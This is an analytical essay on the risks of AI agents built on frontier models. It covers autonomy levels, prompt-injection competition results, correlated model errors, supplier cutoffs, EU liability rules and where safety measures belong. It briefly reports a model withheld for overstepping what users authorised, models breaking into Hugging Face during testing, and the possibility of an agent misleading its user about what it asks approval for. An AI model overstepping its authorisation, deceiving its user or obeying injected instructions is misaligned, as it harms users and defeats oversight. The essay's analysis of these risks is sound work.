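On 28 September 2026, OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra, partly because the model overstepped what users had authorised. The next day, the company launched Dots, personal agents that run on its existing models and can act without being asked. According to CBS News' *Sam Altman unveils "dots," OpenAI's new AI personal agent*, a dot can schedule meetings, arrange travel and debug computer systems.

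Some critics think applications built on frontier models deserve at least as much attention as the next model. They object that agents have too much control, that attackers can hijack these agents, that products built on the same few models fail in the same way, and that builders depend on suppliers who can cut off their access and may not take responsibility for the results. A company can fix one of these problems and still have the others. For example, an agent that always asks permission can still mislead its user about what it is asking for.

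### How much control to hand over

Margaret Mitchell, who helped write the DAIR Institute's criticism of the 2023 pause letter, also objects to fully autonomous agents. In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh et al., 2025), she and three colleagues at Hugging Face argue that the more control people hand to an agent, the greater the risk to people. They sort AI systems into five levels by what the model decides and what people still decide.

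| Level | What the model controls | Illustration |
|---|---|---|
| Simple processor | Nothing about how the program runs | Summarises an email |
| Router | Which of the developer's paths the program takes | Sorts email into "reply" and "archive" |
| Tool call | Which tool to use, and with what input | Looks up a date in a calendar |
| Multi-step agent | Which steps to take, in what order, and when to stop | Plans a trip across several websites |
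| Fully autonomous agent | What new code to write and run | Writes a program for a job that none of its tools can do |

A simple processor that makes a mistake produces a bad summary, which the user can ignore. In a multi-step agent, one mistake can lead to another before anyone looks. If an agent makes a mistake in 1% of its steps, independently each time, the chance of at least one mistake in a 50-step job is

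$$1-0.99^{50}\approx 39\%.$$

Many of these mistakes would be harmless, and a good agent would notice and fix some of them. But the calculation shows why a model that seems reliable in conversation can be unreliable on a long task.

Mitchell and her colleagues reject agents at the top level for security reasons. At the other four levels, developers choose the code an agent can use, so they can, for example, stop it from contacting strangers. A top-level agent writes and runs its own code, so it can create a way around such restrictions that the developers didn't anticipate.

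They also discuss the risk that an agent connected to its user's bank account for shopping could empty the account. In early 2025, they wrote that this concern had kept technology companies from releasing agents that buy things autonomously. Less than two years later, Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*, reported that OpenAI's Dots can browse the web, send emails and make purchases, depending on which accounts the user connects. On 2 December, OpenAI extended access from subscribers paying $100 a month to those paying $20.

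OpenAI leaves some decisions to the user. In one example in OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, a dot notices that a recently bought television is now $300 cheaper and checks the shop's price-match policy, but starts a refund request only once the user approves. According to Xcelcor's *ChatGPT dots can now sign in to websites for you* (2026), which goes through OpenAI's help pages, a dot is designed to ask before making a payment or booking, and users have to change passwords and transfer money themselves. If the user connects a password manager, the model doesn't see the password.

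These rules deal with much of the bank account example, but they leave gaps. After a user approves a sign-in, the dot stays signed in until the session expires, so one approval can cover many later visits. Users can also let a dot open new websites without asking, though OpenAI recommends against it. Users can't currently view or delete a dot's individual memories.

It would be safer to ask about everything only if people read every request carefully. Suppose an agent's proposed action is wrong with probability $p$, the user would catch the mistake with probability $q$, the mistake would cost $L$, and each request takes up $c$ worth of the user's time. Asking is worthwhile when

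$$pqL>c.$$

If 1% of actions are wrong, the user catches half of the mistakes, and each request takes 50 cents' worth of attention, the agent should ask before any action that could lose more than $100. A user who gets 40 requests a day will soon approve most of them without reading them, so $q$, the share of mistakes caught, falls. OpenAI's arrangement follows this logic fairly well, since it reserves the strictest rules for money and passwords. It works less well for an email that damages a friendship or reveals a secret, because the agent can't easily judge how much such a mistake would matter, and a fixed rule can't easily account for it.

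The evidence in Mitchell and colleagues' paper is mostly conceptual. They collected descriptions of agents from research, product marketing, surveys and news, and considered how greater autonomy affects 14 values, such as privacy and safety, but they did not count accidents. Their main historical case is from 1980, when American computers wrongly indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were approaching, and people discovered the error by comparing different warning systems. The case is a strong reason to keep people in charge of nuclear weapons, but it is weaker evidence that people should keep control of everyday tasks, such as claiming a refund on a television.

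Their top level has also become harder to identify. They define full autonomy as writing and running code beyond constraints set in advance. Coding agents now write and run code all day, usually within some limits. A dot probably does too, since it has its own computer and can build a website. Whether it counts as fully autonomous depends on how well those limits hold, which security testing would have to determine. OpenAI's own research environments failed such a test twice in 2026.

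Mitchell and her colleagues don't oppose agents in general. They expect agents that keep people in control to bring benefits, such as helping a blind person use a busy staircase. They recommend clear labels for levels of autonomy, reliable ways to override an agent, and better ways to check that it stays within its limits. OpenAI could accept all of this and keep selling Dots. Its reasons for withholding GPT-6.1 Astra suggest it already agrees that whether an agent follows its instructions matters as much as how capable it is.

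### Instructions hidden in what an agent reads

A language model receives its user's request and the web page it is reading as one stream of text, and it can't reliably distinguish the instructions it should follow from the rest. Attackers exploit this through prompt injection, usually by hiding hostile instructions in a web page, email or document that an agent will read. An agent asked only for a summary might follow the hidden instructions and send the user's private files to someone else.

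*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), from the security company Gray Swan AI and Britain's AI Security Institute, describes the largest public test of the problem up to that time. Over a month in March and April 2025, almost 2,000 people competed for $171,800 in prizes by trying to make agents break their rules in 44 simulated settings, such as shopping and health care. The agents ran on 22 leading models, some not yet released. Of about 1.8 million attempts, more than 62,000 succeeded, or roughly 1 in 29. Under repeated attack, every model broke its rules for every kind of behaviour tested.

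Attackers succeeded in 27.1% of sessions when they hid instructions in outside material, compared with 5.7% when they addressed the agent directly. When they tried to make the agent take a forbidden action, the rates were 36.8% and 4.2%. An agent that reads outside material on its user's behalf, as a dot does, is therefore exposed to the more effective kind of attack.

An ordinary user can't infer from these percentages how likely an attack is to succeed. The participants were motivated, many were experts, and they found out immediately whether each attempt had worked, so they could keep improving their attacks. But real attackers can practise too, and they need only one success. The organisers later tried about 4,700 of the best attacks on 19 models. A single attempt broke the rules for 20% to 60% of the tested behaviours, depending on the model. Within ten attempts, the figure was close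 to 100% for most models.

Newer models resist prompt injection better. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, it reported results from a later Gray Swan test in which about 1 in 20 single attacks succeeded. When an attacker could try ten different attacks, at least one succeeded against about a third of the targets. That is close to the 40% expected if the attempts had been independent, so retrying helped the attacker nearly as much as it could. The one-third rate, now a year old, was a large improvement but still far too high for an agent with access to someone's email.

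The competition's organisers found little connection between a model's ability and its resistance to attack. GPT-4.5 was roughly ten times the size of GPT-4o and much more capable, but its resistance did not improve in proportion. Longer reasoning helped one model slightly and made almost no difference to another. Developers therefore can't assume that the next model will solve prompt injection, nor can people who want to delay that model expect the delay to protect anyone who uses an agent today.

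Xcelcor quotes OpenAI's help pages as saying that the defences in Dots reduce the risk of an unwanted action but "do not eliminate it". Even a low failure rate matters because one hostile web page can reach many agents. If 100,000 agents read the page and 1 in 1,000 obeys it, the attacker hijacks 100 of them.

The more reliable approach is to limit what a fooled agent can do. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Unveils ChatGPT Account Security Controls* describes Lockdown Mode, an optional setting that OpenAI extended to personal accounts in June 2026. The hidden instructions still reach the model, but ordinary software that the model can't override blocks the outgoing connections a thief would use to collect data. Simon Willison, the developer who popularised the term "prompt injection", praised the design but said its existence implies that ChatGPT, in its normal mode, can't fully stop a determined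 attempt to steal data.

Lockdown Mode also turns off live access to connected apps, the ability to change anything in them, and shopping agents. This removes much of what makes an agent useful, and OpenAI recommends the mode only for people and organisations with sensitive data. For everyone else, the company relies on imperfect defences and rules about approval. That is reasonable for a restaurant booking but harder to defend for a work account that holds thousands of other people's records, since those people never agreed to the risk.

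### When many products share a model

Thousands of companies build products on models from a handful of developers. In farming, monoculture means planting the same crop everywhere, so a single disease can destroy a whole region's harvest. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) applies the term to many decision-makers relying on the same algorithm. It shows that a shared algorithm can do harm even when nothing unusual happens, and even if it is more accurate than what it replaces.

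In a small example, two firms each want to hire one of three applicants, two good and one bad. The firms choose in random order, and each takes the highest applicant left on its ranking. A human evaluator ranks the bad applicant first 20% of the time, second 40% and third 40%. An algorithm does better, with 15%, 38% and 47%.

If both firms use the algorithm, they hire the same two people at the top of one list, and the expected number of good hires is

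$$2-(0.15+0.38)=1.47.$$

If each firm uses its own human evaluator, the first makes a good hire 80% of the time. The second evaluates the two remaining people afresh and makes a good hire 68% of the time, for an average total of 1.48 good hires. This is slightly more than the total when both firms use the algorithm, even though the algorithm is the better tool. Each firm would still choose the algorithm whatever the other did, so neither has a reason to go back to human evaluators.

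A company that uses a different model from its competitors may not avoid the problem, because different models often make the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the mistakes of more than 350 models. On one set of 14,042 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong answers, two models that were both wrong picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time by chance. On a second set, they did so 42% of the time, compared with about 13% by chance.

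Kim and colleagues found that models from the same company made more similar mistakes, and that more accurate models did too, even when different companies had built them on different designs. The study covered models from 2025 and earlier, and it isn't clear how far the pattern holds for those of late 2026. If it does hold, buying from several leading developers gives less protection than it seems to.

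Suppose five banks each use a model that wrongly rejects 10% of good loan applicants. The table shows how much the results depend on whether the models make the same mistakes. In the middle row, half of each model's errors are shared by all five, and the rest are independent.

| How the errors are related | All five banks reject the same good applicant | A majority vote of the five models is wrong |
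|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.001% | 0.9% |
| Half shared | 5% | 5.1% |
| Identical | 10% | 10% |

Each bank makes the same number of mistakes in every row. If the banks' errors are independent, a good applicant whom one bank rejects will almost certainly find another that approves them, but if the errors are identical, every bank rejects the same one applicant in ten.

Kim and colleagues found a similar effect when they had 20 models rate real CVs for real jobs. In their simulation, each of 20 firms interviewed the top quarter of applicants. When each firm used a randomly chosen model, about 20% of applicants got no interview, compared with only about 0.3% if the firms had chosen applicants at random. Some of those people may have been unsuitable for the job, so the difference may not all be unfair.

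Other findings from the same study favour monoculture. When the number of jobs was fixed, applicants did better on average if every firm used the same model, because those with offers had more of them and could choose the employer they preferred. With a shared model, sending 30 applications instead of one made an applicant about twice as likely to get a job, compared with seven times as likely when firms chose at random, so people with time to apply everywhere had less of an advantage. Firms also made their best hires with the latest models, which were accurate enough to make up for their similar mistakes.

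Raghavan has since become less worried about monoculture. Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, note that if there are 90 jobs and 100 applicants, ten people will go without a job however the firms choose. A shared algorithm can also be easier to check for discrimination, since there is only one to examine. They agree that several different algorithms contain more information than one, but a single "ensemble" combining them can do at least as well, if anyone can build it in practice. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) bounds how much a hiring market can lose from monoculture and likewise concludes that the danger to overall welfare doesn't seem grave.

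These replies work well for hiring, where the number of places is fairly fixed, but less well for loans, because a bank can lend to everyone who passes its threshold. Hedden and Raghavan accept that people have better chances under a mixture of algorithms if each firm hires everyone above a fixed score, but they doubt hiring works this way.

The replies also don't apply to attacks, because two agents hijacked by the same text aren't competing for a fixed number of places, and both users lose. In the 2025 competition, attacks that worked on one model often worked on others, particularly on models from the same developer and on weaker ones. This is the most worrying kind of shared failure because an attacker can deliberately search for a weakness and then attack every product that has it at the same time.

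Correlated errors also weaken one of the usual safeguards. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) describes a separate check before a dot acts. Such a check is most useful if it catches mistakes that the agent doesn't. Kim and colleagues found that when one model grades another, it tends to mark a wrong answer as right if it would have given the same answer itself. Suppose an agent gets 2% of its actions wrong. A checker that misses 10% of those mistakes lets through 2 bad actions in every 1,000, but one that misses 60% because it makes the same errors as the agent lets through 12. A person or software with fixed rules may know less than a second model but is more likely to fail on different cases from the agent.

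### Losing access to the model

A company that builds on someone else's model can lose access to it at short notice. In June 2025, Anthropic cut off most of the coding tool Windsurf's direct access to Claude models. Windsurf's chief executive, Varun Mohan, said the company had less than five days' warning. OpenAI was reportedly about to buy Windsurf, and the Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan said it would be odd to sell Claude to OpenAI.

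Anthropic had a normal business reason for restricting Windsurf's access to Claude, and Windsurf could still get limited access through other providers and offer its customers competing models. But programmers who had chosen Windsurf for Claude got a worse product because of OpenAI's planned takeover, in which they had no part. The takeover then fell through, Cognition bought what was left of Windsurf, and Anthropic restored the access. An application builder can therefore lose its supplier because the supplier starts to see it as a competitor, which becomes more likely as model developers sell more agents of their own.

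In June 2026, the US government issued an order on foreign nationals that led Anthropic to suspend Claude Fable 5 for every customer. Goldstein noted in *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* (2026) that the Commerce Department cited national security concerns without defining them. A hospital in Spain or a bank in Japan that had just built a product on Fable would have lost it overnight, through no fault of its own and with no obvious way to appeal.

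Builders can prepare by making their products work with a second model. This would have helped Windsurf more than it would help a foreign company worried about another American order, because the US government could apply the same restriction to OpenAI and Google. Such a company would need a supplier outside the United States or an open-weight model that it runs itself.

Nobody can withdraw an open-weight model that people have downloaded. This protects a hospital that relies on it, but also makes a dangerous ability harder to contain. Governments that want to keep the power to recall a model could reduce the disruption by giving notice except in an emergency, and by letting hospitals and similar users keep a restricted version while they find a replacement.

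### Who answers for an agent's mistakes

Suppose a travel company builds a booking agent on another company's model, and the agent books 300 customers into a hotel that doesn't exist. The travel company may blame the model, the model's developer may say the travel company gave it bad instructions and no way to check that a hotel exists, and the customers can't tell who is right.

The EU's AI Act deals with this by giving different duties to the company that makes a general-purpose model and the company that turns it into a product.

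| Company | Main duties |
|---|---|
| Maker of a general-purpose model | Document the model for regulators and for companies that build on it, follow copyright law, and publish a summary of the training data |
| Maker of one of the most capable models | The same, and also test for and reduce large-scale risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure |
| Company that modifies a model heavily | The model maker's duties, but only for the modification |
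| Company that builds an application | Duties that depend on the use, and are heaviest for areas such as hiring and credit |

Model makers have to tell application builders enough about what a model can and can't do for the builders to meet their own duties. A builder that uses a general-purpose product for a high-risk purpose, such as ranking job applicants, takes on the duties of a provider of a high-risk system.

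The third row depends on how much modification counts as heavy. In guidelines from July 2025, the European Commission suggested that a company should normally take on a model maker's responsibilities if its changes use more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. For a model trained with $10^{26}$ operations, the threshold is about $3.3\times10^{25}$.

Few application builders will ever come close to training a model enough to become responsible for it under these rules. The methods of improving a model that Davidson and colleagues compared need far less training than that, and some need none. A company can therefore turn a chatbot into a capable agent, with access to email and money, without taking on that responsibility. The rule protects small companies from having to write safety reports on models they barely understand, but it is based on how much someone has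 trained a model, while an agent's danger depends more on what it can access.

Liability law fills some of the gap. The EU's revised rules on defective products, which cover goods sold from 9 December 2026, treat software as a product. An injured person can claim against the makers of both the finished product and a faulty component, which could include an AI model. The rules cover injury, damage to property and the loss of personal data files, but not purely financial loss, so the travel company's 300 customers would have to rely on their contracts and ordinary consumer law.

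It would be unfair to make the model developer pay for everything, since it can't foresee every use, and unwise to make the application builder pay for everything, since it can't examine or retrain the model. A sensible division would hold each company responsible for what it controls, so the developer would answer for a model that ignores clear limits, and the builder for giving an agent access it didn't need. Both companies would need to keep records of what the agent read, decided and did, so that somebody could find out what went wrong.

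### Securing AI where people use it

In *AI safety is not a model property*, a March 2024 essay in AI Snake Oil, Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that nobody can say whether a model is safe without knowing how someone will use it. Much of the debate about frontier models assumes otherwise. They compare making a model that people can't misuse to making a computer that nobody can use for anything bad.

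The same persuasive email about an unpaid invoice can be an ordinary business letter or an attempt at fraud, and the model has no information about who will send it or whether the invoice exists. A model that refused all such requests would be useless to honest companies, and a criminal could get past one that refused only suspicious requests by leaving out the suspicious details. The email provider is in a better position to detect fraud because it can see that an unknown sender has written to 50,000 people. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that defences against misuse belong mainly outside the model, and they see no meaningful basis for the compute thresholds that policymakers have tried to set.

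Safety engineers have long assessed systems in the setting where people use them. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) calls this "downstream" safety. For a self-driving car, the setting includes the roads, speed limits and weather. Safety work on frontier models is mostly "upstream" and covers general questions, such as whether a model could evade human control or explain how to make a bomb.

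On this view, the objections to applications are mostly reasons to build them better. A bank can limit how much its agent may spend, and an employer can check its screening tool for shared errors, without waiting for a developer to solve alignment. Work on applications also protects people from existing models, which delaying a successor cannot do.

*AI safety is sometimes a model property*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, accepts many of their points but finds their conclusion too general. It argues that some safety measures make sense in the model and others in the product or the setting, and that choosing between them takes judgement in each case. For instance, removing detailed knowledge of dangerous viruses from a model could guard against misuse in every later application. Otherwise, thousands of application builders would each have to block the same questions, and some would fail.

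In 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during testing, which also counts against relying only on safeguards in applications. No customer or product was involved, so no application builder could have prevented it. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote mainly about misuse by people, and their argument is much weaker for a model that does something nobody asked for. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can also remove whatever protections an application adds.

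OpenAI now works at both levels. Containment matters most during training, but OpenAI says alignment and controls in the surrounding system become more important as more people use a model. This seems right, though it means a mistake at either level can be enough to cause harm.

### Growth without a successor

People who want to slow frontier development often say that the world could do well with the models it already has. The signatories of the 2023 letter wanted companies to keep selling existing systems, and the AI Futures Project takes a similar position in *AI 2040: Plan A*. Its head, Daniel Kokotajlo, told Semafor that he and his colleagues are "not exactly de-growthers". The Semafor columnist who interviewed him thought that even if frontier development stopped now, current models could drive years of innovation and economic growth once companies had built enough data centres.

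Building applications on existing models makes restraint much easier to accept, because a government that pauses frontier training can tell voters that they will still get better medical software, cheaper legal help and higher productivity. But most of those gains would come from connecting existing models to more accounts, companies and decisions, which is what critics of applications object to.

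A simple way to express the conflict is to write the yearly harm from agents as

$$H=N\times r\times L,$$

where $N$ is the number of tasks people give them, $r$ is the share that go seriously wrong, and $L$ is the average loss when one does. Holding back a more capable successor mainly keeps $L$ from growing, because the worst thing an agent could do stays roughly the same. It does nothing to limit $N$. According to Forlini, OpenAI says that its new GPT-6.2 Sol handles demanding everyday tasks for about a seventh of what GPT-6 Astra costs. If OpenAI used the saving to run seven times as many tasks, $r$ would have to fall to a seventh of its present level just to keep the total harm from rising.

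During an industry-wide pause, no company could attract customers with a newer model, so companies would compete mostly on what they built with existing ones. That competition would probably push them to offer agents that ask for permission less often and can reach more of their customers' accounts.

Some of these objections are easier to reconcile with rapid growth in applications than others. Mitchell and her colleagues could accept rapid growth in agents that leave people in control. Critics who worry about dependence on a few suppliers might even welcome a pause on larger models, because smaller developers and open-weight models would have time to catch up, giving builders more choice. Prompt injection is the hardest objection to reconcile with rapid growth, because every additional account an agent can reach gives an attacker more to steal, and nobody has a complete defence.

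Governments could combine a pause on successor models with rules for agents. They could require approval for payments and other actions that are hard to reverse, make Lockdown Mode's protections the default for accounts that hold other people's data, and require companies to report serious mistakes. Each rule would make agents less convenient, which would reduce the growth that was supposed to make the pause affordable. Supporters of a pause would then have to base their estimates of its economic cost on the growth that restricted agents could deliver, which is likely to be less than they could promise without the rules.
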